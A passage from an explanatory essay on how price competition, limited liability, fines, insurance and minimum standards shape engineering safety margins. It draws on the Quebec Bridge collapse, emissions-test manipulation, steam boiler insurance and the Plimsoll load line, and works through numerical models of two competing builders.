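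The number of cars also dropped suddenly just above the hydrocarbon limit for the full four-minute test. When that limit went from 1.2 to 0.8 grams per mile, the drop moved to just above 0.8 and became about three-quarters larger. The carbon monoxide limit did not change, and the drop just above it stayed roughly the same size.

Inspectors could easily produce this result because they could abort a test twice without reporting it. If they saw that a car was about to fail, they could stop and make a temporary adjustment or test a cleaner car in its place. They also had a motive, since customers tend to return to garages that pass them. The extra passing results clustered at very low emission levels rather than just under the limit, which Pierce and Snyder took as a sign that many inspectors were swapping cars. Anyone looking only for a pile-up just inside the limit could have missed the manipulation,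 so the gap just outside the limit was the better clue.

Pierce and Snyder considered several innocent causes:

- **Early repairs.** Owners might have fixed their cars before the test. But repairs take time to arrange, and the shift appeared in the first hour of business on 1 April. Owners also had little reason to repair early, because a retest after repair was free.
- **Early tests.** Owners of dirty cars might have rushed to beat the deadline. But the proportion of older cars coming in did not rise just before the change.
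- **Scrapped cars.** Cars that failed in earlier years might have left the road. Pierce and Snyder accept that this could explain part of the drop at the old limits, but it cannot explain a change overnight.

Someone independent has to measure the same cars again to find out which individual tests were false, because the figures don't reveal this. Massachusetts did so and found substantially higher emissions than its garages had reported.

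With structures, a cluster of designs just above the minimum factor of safety has more innocent explanations, because designers are free to choose their margin. Reviewers send back designs that fall short, so those designs may never reach the records. Steel plate comes in standard thicknesses, which makes some factors of safety more common than others. The minimum may also be about right, in which case even a builder who bore the whole cost of a collapse would choose it.

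A change in the minimum helps to distinguish these explanations. Suppose a code lowers its minimum factor from 1.6 to 1.5 without any new knowledge about loads or materials. If the designs clustered at 1.6 move to 1.5 within a few years, designers were building to the minimum. If they had chosen 1.6 because they judged it right, or because of plate sizes, most designs would stay there. A move to 1.5 shows only that the minimum sets the margin, so a regulator still has to work out whether the minimum is high enough.

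### Separating the causes at Quebec

The records of a single failure can show which incentives people faced and which way those incentives pushed. The Quebec Bridge, with a main span of 1,800 feet, would have been the longest cantilever bridge in the world. It collapsed during construction on 29 August 1907, killing 75 workers. Three engineers reviewed the contracts, letters and drawings for the Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908), which makes it possible to examine the suspected causes one at a time.

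**The penalty for lateness.** The builder, the Phoenix Bridge Company, had agreed to pay $5,000 for each month it ran past the end of 1908. The commission found that, because of hurry, the engineers never revised their estimate of the bridge's own weight after lengthening the span. It thought this mistake alone would have condemned the finished bridge. Brady, in *The Quebec Bridge collapse*, puts the extra weight at 10% and the extra stress at 7%. But the faulty design of the members that buckled came before the rush, so haste was not the main cause of the collapse.

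The bridge's owner, the Quebec Bridge Company, paid Phoenix by the pound, so Phoenix had no reason to leave steel out. But in 1899 bidders had offered a fixed price for the whole job, which rewarded using less steel. Phoenix's plan used about 23,000 tons, compared with 27,400 in its closest rival's, and Phoenix won with a price about 1% lower. The commission later concluded that nobody could have built Phoenix's design with so little steel.

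Theodore Cooper, the owner's consulting engineer, approved the design and in practice controlled the whole project, because the chief engineer, E. A. Hoare, lacked the technical knowledge. Cooper's fee was too small even for his own work, and he paid his assistants out of it. The commission found that he had no time to check the data and theories behind the design. Low pay gave him no reason to want a thinner bridge, but it weakened the checking. He also refused to let the government appoint another engineer to review his decisions, because this would have made him "a subordinate". The government gave way.

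**High allowable stresses.** Cooper let the steel carry 21,000 pounds per square inch in normal use and 24,000 in extreme conditions, when the usual figure was 16,000, according to STRUCTURE magazine's *Quebec Bridge, The First Failure, 1907*. For steel of the same strength, that cuts the factor of safety by between a quarter and a third. The commission called these stresses higher than any established by past practice, although according to one of its appendices, New York City had already adopted stresses as high for its own great bridges. Peter Szlapka, Phoenix's designer, argued that they were justified because most of the load on such a large bridge was its own weight. Engineers can usually predict a bridge's weight better than its traffic, so this could have justified a smaller factor of safety, but in this case they had got the weight wrong.

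The members that buckled were huge columns made of steel plates joined by light lattice bars. Engineers had no reliable theory for columns of that size. The commission thought they could have built a safe bridge, but only by using considerably more metal to make up for what they did not know. Phoenix had found money for tests, but Cooper declined them for lack of time. After the collapse, engineers tested one-third-scale columns, which failed explosively because the lattice could not hold the plates together. *Collapse of the Quebec Bridge, 1907* (Pearson and Delatte, 2006) also reports the lattice as the main cause.

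The commission ruled out a desire to economise, but its own documents make that hard to accept fully. In June 1899 the Quebec Bridge Company had about $50,000 in share subscriptions and faced bids of more than $2.4 million. Cooper recommended the longer span on condition that he could raise the stresses, and asked for instructions to make changes that would cut costs without weakening the bridge. The letters suggest he sincerely believed this was possible. Shortage of money influenced which changes he looked for, and confidence in his own judgement persuaded him they were safe.

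### Drift or overconfidence

Petroski explains the bridge failures mainly by psychology. Writing for the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC) in 2006, he blamed the "hubris and complacency" that follow long success. Sibly and Walker suspected that 30 years was long enough for one generation of engineers to forget why the previous one had been careful.

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen put more weight on everyday pressure. In his model, people have some freedom in how they do their work, as long as the organisation stays solvent, the workload stays bearable and the operation stays safe. Managers push to cut costs, and workers look for easier ways to do the job. Both pressures move practice towards the limit of safe operation, and nobody notices how close it is because each small step usually does no harm. Psych Safety's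 *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, a summary of the paper, adds his point that people never follow rules to the letter. An investigator who compares their behaviour with the rulebook after an accident will therefore always find an "error", which does little to explain why the accident happened.

Cost pressure and overconfidence would both shrink margins over time, so we can't tell them apart from a falling trend alone. Comparing firms with different incentives would give better evidence. If cost pressure is the cause, margins should fall fastest where firms compete hardest on price and can pass on the risk, and hold up better where the owner pays for both the steel and the failures. If overconfidence is the cause, margins should fall in both groups after a long run without accidents. A good comparison would be between oil companies that built tankers for their own use and independent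 owners who could sell theirs.

If overconfidence is shrinking the margin, we would expect designers to add strength after a famous collapse frightens them, even if no rule or price has changed, and then cut it back as memories fade. The Forth Bridge, which British engineers built after the Tay disaster, was so massive that Cooper called it "the clumsiest structure ever designed by man". The replacement for the Quebec Bridge weighed two and a half times as much as the original. But a disaster also makes clients and governments willing to pay for more strength, so incentives could explain these cases too. Designers working in a country or industry where the collapse changed no rules or budgets would give a cleaner test.

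Letters and minutes can also help distinguish cost pressure from overconfidence. Under cost pressure, somebody has usually noticed the thin margin and argued unsuccessfully for spending more. Overconfident people explain the warnings away. In 1846 the inspector who passed the Dee Bridge disliked the design and all but admitted approving it because so many similar bridges seemed to be working. At Quebec, the bend in one column grew from 19 to 57 millimetres in two weeks, and Cooper and Phoenix supposed at first that the column had been damaged before installation or by a knock. But a government bridge engineer, Robert Douglas, had criticised the high stresses four years earlier, and his superior had sided with Cooper. The engineer Irfan Alvi, in STRUCTURE magazine (2015), lists both cost-cutting and hubris among the causes at Quebec.

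Margins bunched at the legal minimum would be evidence of cost pressure. A firm that cuts its margin only to save money has a reason to stop at the minimum, while a designer who believes that less is enough may ask for permission to go below it, as Cooper did. The tanker yards also went below the written rules, but honest mistakes should sometimes have added steel, and in Devanney's experience the yards' departures never did.

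## Modelling what each firm gains by cutting the margin

Bunched designs and old letters can show that price pressure is reducing a safety margin. To measure that pressure and find a rule that would offset it, an investigator has to estimate what each firm gains by spending less. A model of two builders, with invented figures, shows how to make this estimate.

### Two builders and one contract

Two builders bid to put up the same building. The basic structure costs both of them the same. On top of that, each can spend x million pounds on safety margin, for instance on thicker columns. A building with no margin has a 2% chance of collapsing at some point in its life, and every £1.39m of margin halves that chance:

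chance of failure = 0.02 × e^(−x/2)

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718. A collapse costs everyone together £500m, including deaths, injuries and rebuilding, but the builder itself loses only part of this, H million pounds. It picks the x that makes its own expected cost as small as possible:

own cost = x + H × 0.02 × e^(−x/2)

Each extra pound spent on margin prevents less expected loss than the one before. A builder that looks only at its own costs therefore keeps spending until another pound would save it just one pound, which happens at x = 2 ln(H/100), where ln is the natural logarithm. If H is £100m or less, even the first pound saves the builder no more than it costs, so the builder spends nothing.

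Builder A is a large company that would lose £200m in a collapse. Builder B is smaller and would go bankrupt if it had to pay more than £100m.

| Who chooses the margin | Loss they count (£m) | Spending on margin (£m) | Chance of failure | Own cost (£m) | Cost to everyone (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who pays for everything | 500 | 3.22 | 0.4% | 5.22 | 5.22 |
| Builder A | 200 | 1.39 | 1% | 3.39 | 6.39 |
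| Builder B | 100 | 0 | 2% | 2.00 | 10.00 |

If both builders bid at cost and the client takes the lowest price, B wins by £1.39m. Each builder's expected loss from a collapse is £2m (1% of £200m for A, 2% of £100m for B), so the whole difference in price is the margin that A added and B left out. The total cost is almost twice what it could be, and people other than B bear £8m of the £10m.

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell (1986) worked out the general case. A firm with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because it cannot pay more. He showed that if firms must pay for any accident they cause, those below some level of assets take no care, and above that level care rises with assets.

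### Why the firm with least to lose wins

B has an advantage whatever the exact shape of the failure curve. At any given margin, B expects to lose less than A, so B's lowest possible cost is always below A's. *Procurement and Accidents* (Ganuza and Gomez, 2014) proves a version of this for auctions in which bidders differ in both their assets and their building costs. If building costs are equal, the contract goes to the bidder with the fewest assets.

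More competition makes this worse. Clients usually invite more bids to get a better deal, but this can also lead to a weaker building. If builders' possible losses are spread evenly between £100m and £500m, the bidder with the least to lose has on average £200m at stake when there are three bidders and £140m when there are nine. In the model, a builder with £200m at stake accepts a 1% chance of failure, and one with £140m accepts 1.4%.

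A large company such as A can still beat B if its ordinary construction costs are more than £1.39m lower, which is a little under 3% on a £50m building. Large contractors often save that much by buying in bulk. The undercutting therefore matters most in trades where all the firms use similar methods and pay similar prices for materials, as the tanker yards did.

Weak firms have a second reason to bid low. A project's cost is uncertain at the time of bidding, and a firm near bankruptcy keeps the profit if the cost turns out low but loses little if it turns out high. In *Wild Bids. Gambling for Resurrection in Procurement Contracts*, Calveras, Ganuza and Hauk (2003) concluded that the winner of such an auction is likely to be in financial difficulty.

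There is evidence that small firms take less care because they have less to lose. In 2001 Texas required oil and gas drillers to buy private insurance for damage beyond their own assets. In the model, this raised H for small drillers and barely changed it for large ones. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) compared the two groups before and after the change. Violations of water protection rules fell noticeably among small drillers and did not change among large ones, according to *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study. Part of the fall came from small drillers producing less, and the ones with the worst records left the business. Most of their production moved to larger firms with better records, so the old rules had kept careless firms in the market as well as making firms careless.

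### Adding a minimum standard

A minimum standard stops B from undercutting A with a thinner margin. If the law requires £3.22m of margin, neither builder wants to spend more, so both spend exactly that. A's cost is then £4.02m and B's is £3.62m. B still wins because it has less to lose, but the client gets an equally strong building from either. The price rises by £1.62m, and the expected cost of collapse falls from £10m to £2m. If the building collapses, the victims can recover only £100m from B, compared with £200m from A.

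A lax standard helps less. Suppose the law requires only £1m of margin. A would still choose £1.39m, at a cost of £3.39m. B spends exactly £1m, at a cost of £2.21m, and wins. The chance of failure is 1.2% and the total cost to everyone is £7.07m, which is less than £10m but more than if A had won and built with its preferred margin. An investigator surveying the finished buildings would find them all at the £1m minimum, even though one of the two bidders wanted to build something stronger and lost the work because of it.

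### The fine calculation

Both results assume that builders obey the standard. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) sets out the usual rule, which is that a firm breaks the law if its gain exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of detection. B's cost is £3.62m if it obeys the strict standard and £2.00m if it ignores it, so it gains £1.62m by cheating. If inspectors catch one cheat in twenty, the fine has to exceed £1.62m ÷ 0.05, or about £32m, to deter B.

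A gains much less than B from ignoring the standard, because a collapse would cost A more. A saves £0.63m by ignoring it, so a fine of £13m is enough to make it comply. Any fine between £13m and £32m deters A but not B. With a fine of £20m, A complies and bids £4.02m, while B spends nothing on margin, adds £1m to its bid to cover the fine it may have to pay, and wins at £3.00m. The chance of failure is then 2%, the same as with no rule. A flat fine also gives a builder that has decided to cheat no reason to keep the shortfall small.

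A tougher standard can even make things worse. Suppose B is also a less efficient builder, with ordinary costs £1.5m above A's. With no standard, A bids £3.39m against B's £3.50m and wins, so the building has a 1% chance of failure. Then the government introduces the strict standard but hardly enforces it. If A obeys, perhaps because a big company is an obvious target for inspectors and lawsuits, its bid rises to £4.02m. B ignores the rule and wins with the same £3.50m bid, so the less efficient firm gets the job and the chance of failure doubles. Ganuza and Gomez call this the "liability curse". In their example, a tiny increase in the legal standard of care shifts the contract from a solvent firm to one with higher costs and no assets, and the care taken drops almost to zero.

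Fines are also limited by what a firm can pay. If inspectors caught only one cheat in a hundred, deterring B would take a fine of £162m, but B has only £100m. No fine can deter B unless the chance of detection is above 1.6%. A regulator who does not know what a firm saves by cheating can instead use Polinsky and Shavell's formula, which sets the fine at the harm divided by the chance of detection. B's cheating adds £6.4m to other people's expected losses, so at a 5% chance of detection the formula gives a fine of £128m. B cannot pay that either, but the threat of losing everything it has would still deter it.

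In Polinsky and Shavell's simplest model, the cheapest way to deter people is to set the fine as high as they can pay and catch them rarely, because inspections cost money and fines don't. They give several reasons not to go that far, including that courts may be less willing to convict when the penalty is ruinous and that offenders put more effort into hiding. Structures give a further reason, because an inspector who finds a thin column before the concrete sets can have it corrected.

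Actual enforcement is often far weaker than any of these figures would require. EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High* reports figures from the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, showing that the federal workplace safety agency has enough inspectors to visit each workplace once in 191 years and that its average penalty for a serious violation is $4,678. If visits were random, the expected penalty for a lasting violation would be about $24 a year, and the fine would have to be $191,000 to deter an employer who saves $1,000 a year by leaving a machine unguarded. Inspectors are more likely to visit dangerous workplaces, but the chance of a visit would have to be about forty times higher for a $4,678 fine to deter that employer. In English building control, Hackitt similarly found that penalties were weak and that regulators often did not pursue enforcement at all.

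### Which numbers an investigator can find

The cost of extra margin is the easiest input to estimate, because engineers can price thicker columns and economists can infer firms' costs from their bids. *Comparing Public Procurement Auctions* (Decarolis, 2017) does the latter with a model of bidding estimated from Italian public contracts. However, *Awarding price, contract performance, and bids screening* (Decarolis, 2014) found that when Italy began awarding public works to the lowest bidder, at least half the saving from lower prices disappeared as contractors renegotiated after winning. The study measured this effect by using the different times at which the rule was adopted in different places. A firm's bid may therefore be lower than the price at which it expects to do the work.

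A firm's possible loss, H, is roughly its assets plus its insurance cover, and a regulator can demand documents that show both. Some public clients require bidders to buy a surety bond, a guarantee from a bank or insurer that pays out if the contractor fails to meet its obligations. The bank or insurer checks the firm's finances first and charges weaker firms more. Where many bidders need bonds, the bond prices give an up-to-date estimate of which firms have a low H.

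Failure chances are harder to estimate. Accident records work well for frequent events such as car crashes or workplace injuries, but few buildings collapse. Take 1,000 buildings with a life of 50 years and the same risk each year. About four would collapse in that time if they all had the best margin, which gives each a 0.4% chance of failure over its life, and about twenty would if they had no margin. With no margin, the expected number of collapses in the first five years is two, and there is a 14% chance of seeing none. A regulator who took five years without a collapse as evidence of a safe margin could easily be wrong.

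Insurance prices can fill part of this gap, because a premium includes the insurer's own estimate of the chance of a claim. In the model, insuring B for £100m over the building's life should cost about £2m with no margin and £0.4m with £3.22m of margin, plus the insurer's overheads. But Shavell points out that premiums can reflect only the precautions insurers can observe. The Texas insurers looked at drillers' finances and safety records. An insurer that judged builders the same way would base its premium on the firm's past and learn little about the strength of this frame.

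The hardest number to estimate is how quickly the chance of failure falls as spending rises. This requires comparing projects that are alike in everything but their margin, and firms rarely provide such a comparison, so economists often have to use engineers' estimates of the relationship. *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini, 2016) does this to value safety improvements among contractors working for Acea, a utility in Rome. It uses a statistical model from Acea's engineers, which links compliance with safety rules to fatal accidents, to estimate the benefit at €3.5m to €5.3m a year. This figure is based on the model's predictions rather than a count of deaths avoided.

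### When the failure curve is wrong

The curve is the least certain input, so the table below shows how the answers change when it is wrong. Each row keeps the same two builders and changes one fact about the building. The last column gives the result if a regulator has set the standard at £3.22m based on the original curve. All amounts are in millions of pounds.

| The true failure curve | Best spending | Lowest cost to everyone | Cost if B chooses the margin | Cost with a £3.22m standard |
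|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the regulator believes | 3.22 | 5.22 | 10.00 | 5.22 |
| Margin works half as well (£2.77m to halve the risk) | 3.67 | 7.67 | 10.00 | 7.69 |
| Margin works twice as well (£0.69m to halve the risk) | 2.30 | 3.30 | 5.69 | 3.62 |
| Risk with no margin is 4% | 4.61 | 6.61 | 11.39 | 7.22 |
| Risk with no margin is 0.2% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.42 |

In the first four rows the regulator's standard is better than leaving the choice to B, even though the curve is wrong by a factor of two in three of them. In the last row the building was never very dangerous, and the standard wastes £2.42m. With the original slope, the standard is worth having if the risk with no margin is above about 0.8%. A regulator can therefore set a useful standard with rough knowledge of the slope, but has to be reasonably sure that the risk with no margin is high enough to justify it.

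Spending on margin can be close to the best amount even when failure is more likely than the regulator promised. If margin works half as well as the regulator believes, £3.22m is still very close to the best amount to spend, but the chance of failure is 0.9% instead of the promised 0.4%. An error that extra strength does not fix would have the same effect. Suppose every building shares a design mistake that adds 0.5 percentage points to its chance of failure, however strong its columns are. The mistake raises the cost to everyone by £2.5m but gives no builder a reason to spend more or less, so their bids would not reveal it.

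The fine needed also depends on the curve. At a 5% chance of detection, the fine that deters B rises from £32m to £42m if margin works half as well, and to £61m if the risk with no margin is only 0.2%. B acts on the risk it perceives, so if it thinks a true risk of 2% is only 0.2%, it sees almost no benefit in the margin and it takes a £61m fine to deter it. Overconfidence therefore adds to price pressure, and a fine based on the true risk will be too small for the firms that underestimate that risk most.

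### Buyers who can see the margin

So far the client has looked only at the price. Now suppose that it can see exactly how much margin each builder offers and will bear whatever part of the £500m loss the builder cannot pay. The client then compares the builders on price plus its own expected loss. If the structure collapsed, the client would bear £400m of the loss with B and £300m with A. Both builders now do best by offering £3.22m of margin, and the client's total is £5.22m with either. B's price is £0.40m lower, but the client's expected loss with B is higher by the same amount, so B no longer gains an advantage by undercutting A, even without regulation.

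This depends on the client bearing the rest of the loss. If half of it falls on neighbours and passers-by, B offers £2.20m of margin and wins again, but by only £0.31m. The chance of failure is then 0.67%, much better than 2% but worse than the best level of 0.4%. Making quality visible to a developer who will soon sell the building would achieve much less. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), which models competing AI firms, finds a similar split: competition over safety raises spending on it, while competition that squeezes profits holds that spending down.

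Reputation can partly serve the same purpose when buyers cannot see inside the frame. If B expected a collapse to cost it another £100m in lost future business, it would have as much to lose as A and would choose A's margin. But reputations based on collapses form slowly, because 98 of every 100 buildings with no margin would stand for their whole lives. A builder with a clean record may therefore have been lucky.

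A reputation based on inspections works faster. The arithmetic is the same as for a fine, but customers impose the penalty. If an inspector catches one cheat in twenty and publishes the result, B will stay honest only if its reputation is worth more than £32m in future profits. If inspectors check half of all buildings, £3.2m is enough. Unlike a fine, the lost business can also exceed what the firm now owns.

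Acea tried something close to this in 2007. Its auditors began scoring contractors who maintained the electricity grid on 136 points of safety and quality, and a few months later the company announced that the scores would count towards winning future contracts. Decarolis and colleagues found that contractors complied with about 25% of the points inspected before the announcement. Compliance passed 80% before Acea had awarded any contracts under the new system, then settled at around 90% for at least ten years. Practically every contractor improved, and those who had been bidding suspiciously low stopped. This suggests that compliance rose more because firms changed their behaviour than because better firms replaced them.

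The prices Acea paid did not change significantly overall, compared with those paid by other Italian buyers of similar work. They fell at first, when firms were competing for contracts on which they could earn a score, and rose later, once most firms had a good score and had to pay to keep it. The later rise suggests that the improvement had some cost, as better margins always do in the model.

Auditors working for the buyer produced the scores, which could have made the scheme look more effective than it was. But long blackouts also became less common among Acea's customers, both in absolute terms and compared with other utilities, while leaks did not improve in its water network, which the scheme did not cover. Contractors improved most on the points that counted most towards the score. They will pay less attention to anything an audit leaves out or weighs too lightly, and audits are likely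 to leave out hidden structural flaws.

Acea scored bids for only about a year, over 36 auctions, because its lawyers feared that the scoring broke European procurement rules. The company went back to choosing on price alone but kept the audits and let its inspectors block payment to any contractor whose site had major violations. A blocked payment works like a fine that a contractor cannot escape by going bankrupt, because the buyer still holds the money.

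## Choosing between liability, insurance and a minimum standard

Acea could block payments because it was the customer. Neighbours and passers-by have no payment to withhold, so they depend on the law. A government can make firms pay for the harm they cause (liability), require them to buy insurance, or set a minimum standard. All three can push a firm like builder B, which has the least to lose, towards a stronger building, but they affect different parts of its calculation and fail in different circumstances.

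### Liability

Liability raises the loss a firm expects if its product fails, and lets the firm decide how to respond. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) compares liability with safety regulation on four points: who knows most about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it would be sued, and what each system costs to run.

Liability often has an advantage over regulation because the people creating a risk know more about it than officials do. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell gives the example of someone chopping down a tree near a neighbour's garage. That person can see how dangerous the job is, but no official could know. The advantage disappears for dangers that everyone understands, such as carrying explosives through a tunnel, and for those that take medical or ecological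 expertise to assess.

Regulation often has an advantage over liability because those who cause harm may be unable to pay for it or may never be sued. A hotel fire or a burst dam can cost far more than the owner has. Victims may not sue because they can't trace the harm to its source, because it appears decades later, or because each of them has lost too little to bother. If builder A, the larger company, expected only an even chance of being sued after a collapse, it would count a £200m loss as £100m. It would then spend nothing on margin, just like B. Contracts can also remove liability, even when the harm is as easy to trace as a collapsed building. Devanney complains that shipyards, which decide how much steel goes into a tanker, have no real liability for what they build.

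Liability is cheaper to run than inspection if it works, because nobody has to investigate a building that stays up. Suppose an inspection costs £20,000 and the lawsuits after each collapse cost £2m. Inspecting 1,000 buildings costs £20m. If each building has a 0.4% chance of collapse, lawsuits cost £8m on average. But if builders respond to weak liability by leaving out the safety margin, the chance rises to 2% and lawsuits cost £40m on average.

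Shavell's model shows why combining liability with a minimum standard can be better than using either alone. Each firm would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm in an accident, and only the firm knows how much. Spending x dollars on care reduces the chance of an accident to e^(−x/10). The best spending ranges from $69 for the least dangerous firm to $92 for the most dangerous. A regulator who knows only the range of harm has to set one standard for everyone, and the best is $86.12, which is right for a firm with the average harm of $55,000. Under liability, each firm adjusts its spending to its own risk, but all of them spend too little if they might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay.

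The table gives the average cost per firm, counting both care and expected harm, for three of Shavell's cases. If every firm spent the ideal amount on care, the average would be $94.6.

| Firm's assets and chance of a lawsuit | Liability alone | Standard alone | Both | Best standard when combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | $94.7 | $96.1 | $94.7 | $70 |
| $70,000 and 65% | $96.2 | $96.1 | $96.0 | $76 |
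| $60,000 and 50% | $99.4 | $96.1 | $96.1 | $86.12 |

Shavell ranks liability ahead of the standard in the middle case, but by his formula the two are within five cents of each other. Combining them is never worse than using the better one alone, though in this example it is never much better. The combination mainly protects against misjudging liability. If a regulator sets the $70 standard because liability looks strong, but it is as weak as in the bottom row, the average cost rises by about $3. The opposite mistake, setting an $86.12 standard where liability is strong, raises it by about $1.10. The stricter standard is therefore safer when nobody is sure how well liability works.

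Shavell also considers a regulator who knows something about the risk that firms don't. If accidents do $10,000 more harm than firms expect, the best combined standard in the top row rises from $70 to $81. If accidents do $10,000 less harm than firms expect, firms are already taking enough care and the best standard is zero. A standard can therefore correct for firms' overconfidence, which liability cannot do.

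Courts make mistakes too, and the fear of losing an undeserved lawsuit can put firms off useful work. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that meeting a safety standard should sometimes protect a firm from lawsuits entirely, and sometimes only reduce the penalty. Full protection removes a firm's reason to go beyond the minimum when it knows of a danger that the regulator missed. Shavell notes that, under the usual legal principle, obeying a regulation does not make a firm immune from liability.

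### What insurance does to the calculation

Suppose the law makes both builders insure against the whole £500m cost of a collapse. If the insurer can see each builder's margin and sets premiums accurately, each builder pays the full expected cost of a collapse through its premium. Both then spend the best amount on margin, £3.22m. If the insurer can't see the margin, it has to charge both the same, so neither gains by spending on columns. Both spend nothing, and the premium settles at £10m.

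For B this is no worse than having no insurance. But A would have spent £1.39m without it, so the uninformed insurer raises A's chance of collapse from 1% to 2%. Shavell's *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* describes early opposition to selling liability insurance at all, on the grounds that it would weaken the law's power to deter.

B would not choose to buy either policy. Even with the well-informed insurer, the margin and premium together cost £5.22m, while B expects to lose only £2m without insurance. Insurance therefore has to be compulsory to reach the firms with the least to lose.

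### Steam boilers

Boiler insurers came close to being informed insurers. A boiler holds water and steam under pressure, and if the shell splits, the steam can throw it hundreds of feet. According to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*, typical pressures rose from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890, and many users turned the pressure up to get more work out of their machines. According to HSB, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, factory owners of the 1850s and 1860s assumed that their boilers would explode and kill a worker or two. HSB's founders set up the company in Connecticut in 1866 to sell insurance and inspection together, hoping that the insurance would give owners a reason to have their boilers inspected.

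Around 1916 Frank Fitch told fellow insurers in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* that inspection took about half of all premium income, and that spending less on it could raise claims by more than it saved. In the ten years to 1915, inspectors found about 1.69 million defects, of which some 184,000 were dangerous. In 1915 they found 1,489 overloaded safety valves. These valves release steam before the pressure gets too high, so an owner who weighs one down reduces the boiler's safety margin.

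But the insurers had a limited stake in preventing the worst accidents. Fitch writes that until a few years earlier, they had considered $5,000 or so the proper average cover for one boiler. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people and destroyed about $250,000 of property. An insurer that would pay only $5,000 has much the same problem as builder B, because most of the harm falls on others. As new laws made employers compensate injured workers, owners bought more cover, which gave insurers more reason to inspect carefully.

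Insurance was also voluntary. Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* (1869) called for inspection by law, with severe penalties for running a condemned boiler. It said existing state supervision was so inefficient that it amounted to almost nothing. The magazine's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (1881) printed Hartford's count of explosions for the previous year. The handbook *Steam* gives a count for 1887 and warns that many explosions went unrecorded.

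| Year | What the count covers | Accidents | People hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | Boiler explosions | 170 | 259 killed, 555 injured |
| 1887 | Boiler explosions | 198 | 652 killed or badly wounded |
| 2000 | All reported accidents with boilers and other pressure vessels | 2,686 | 14 killed |

ASME counts 159 boiler explosions in 1880 and more than 2,000 over the following decade. The country had about 100,000 boilers by 1890, so roughly one in 500 exploded each year. The total had not fallen after twenty years of insurance, but that doesn't prove insurance failed, because the number of boilers was growing and nobody published separate rates for insured and uninsured ones.

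After the Brockton explosion, Massachusetts adopted a short set of rules, including a limit of 25 pounds per square inch for cast-iron boilers. In May 1910 an explosion at a tinplate works in Canton, Ohio, killed at least 15 people, according to Farm Collector, and Ohio passed its own boiler law the next year. ASME then wrote a code that every state could use. Some manufacturers fought the limits on pressure, and one Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company. The first edition is dated 1914 but came out in 1915. Forty-nine states have since written parts of the code into law, according to ASME.

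The figures for 2000 come from two trade magazines' reports of the same official statistics. Bulk Transporter's *Boiler, Pressure Vessel Accidents Post Increase* gives the accident total, which includes many failures far too small to count as explosions. Plumbing & Mechanical's *Boiler, Pressure Vessel Accidents Up 24 Percent in 2000* attributes almost 90% of the accidents to human error. Faulty design or fabrication was the identified cause of only one of the 14 deaths, although six remained unexplained.

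Deaths from boiler explosions per head of population fell about a hundredfold between 1880 and 2000. The code doesn't account for all of that, because over the same period electric motors replaced steam engines in most factories, steel and welding improved, automatic controls took over from tired firemen, and states sent their own inspectors. The best evidence for a legal standard comes from locomotives. Few of their boilers were insured, and Fitch describes their accident record as excessively bad. After a federal commission took over the approval of their design, construction and inspection, explosions fell noticeably within a year or two. That is a short period to judge by, but insurers can hardly have caused the fall.

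### The *Braer*

On 5 January 1993 the tanker *Braer* lost engine power in a storm and ran aground on Shetland with about 85,000 tonnes of crude oil aboard. Steel pipes stored on deck had broken loose and smashed air vents, letting seawater into the fuel. An owner can end up richer after a loss like this, depending on the insurance.

This can happen because a marine hull policy usually pays an agreed sum if the ship is a total loss. If tanker prices have fallen since the sum was agreed, the owner receives more than the ship was worth. A separate liability policy covers claims for the oil, and an international convention limits the owner's share of those claims according to the ship's size. Such an owner has little financial reason to pay for better-protected air vents, and in builder B's calculation the cost of failure would be negative.

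Boiler insurers paid out less than the harm done and spent half their income looking for defects. Hull insurers relied heavily on certificates from classification societies, which the shipowners paid.

### The load line

In his book *Our Seamen* (1873), Samuel Plimsoll, a coal merchant and member of Parliament, accused British shipowners of profiting from wrecks by sending overloaded and over-insured ships to sea. He proposed a minimum standard, a line painted on the hull that had to stay above the water.

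The height of a ship's deck above the water is a safety margin, because a ship with a higher deck can take heavier seas before it floods. That height also costs money on every voyage. A ship that covers 700 square metres of sea carries about 215 tonnes more cargo if it floats 30 centimetres deeper. An owner who left that cargo behind would earn less than a rival who loaded it, and a sailor who refused to board could go to prison for breaking his contract.

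In 1874 a royal commission advised against a load line fixed by law, partly because it thought officials would end up taking over shipowners' responsibility for safety. In July 1875 the government dropped a shipping bill, and Plimsoll called some of his fellow members villains in the House of Commons. After a public outcry Parliament rushed through a temporary act, and the Merchant Shipping Act of 1876 made the line compulsory.

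But the act let each owner put the line wherever he chose, even at the depth he already loaded to. According to a much-repeated story, one captain painted his on the funnel. The rule made owners state their margin publicly but set no minimum. Lloyd's Register then worked out tables showing how high the deck of each kind of ship should stand above the water, and a government committee revised them. In 1890 Parliament passed an amending act that required owners to position the line using official tables. Histories often give the date as 1894, the year of a larger act that restated the rule. Foreign ships could still load deeper in British ports and undercut British ships until a 1906 act extended the rule to them.

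The load line is unusually easy to enforce because anyone on the quay can see whether it is under water. But it guards only against overloading, so a ship with rusted plates can still comply.

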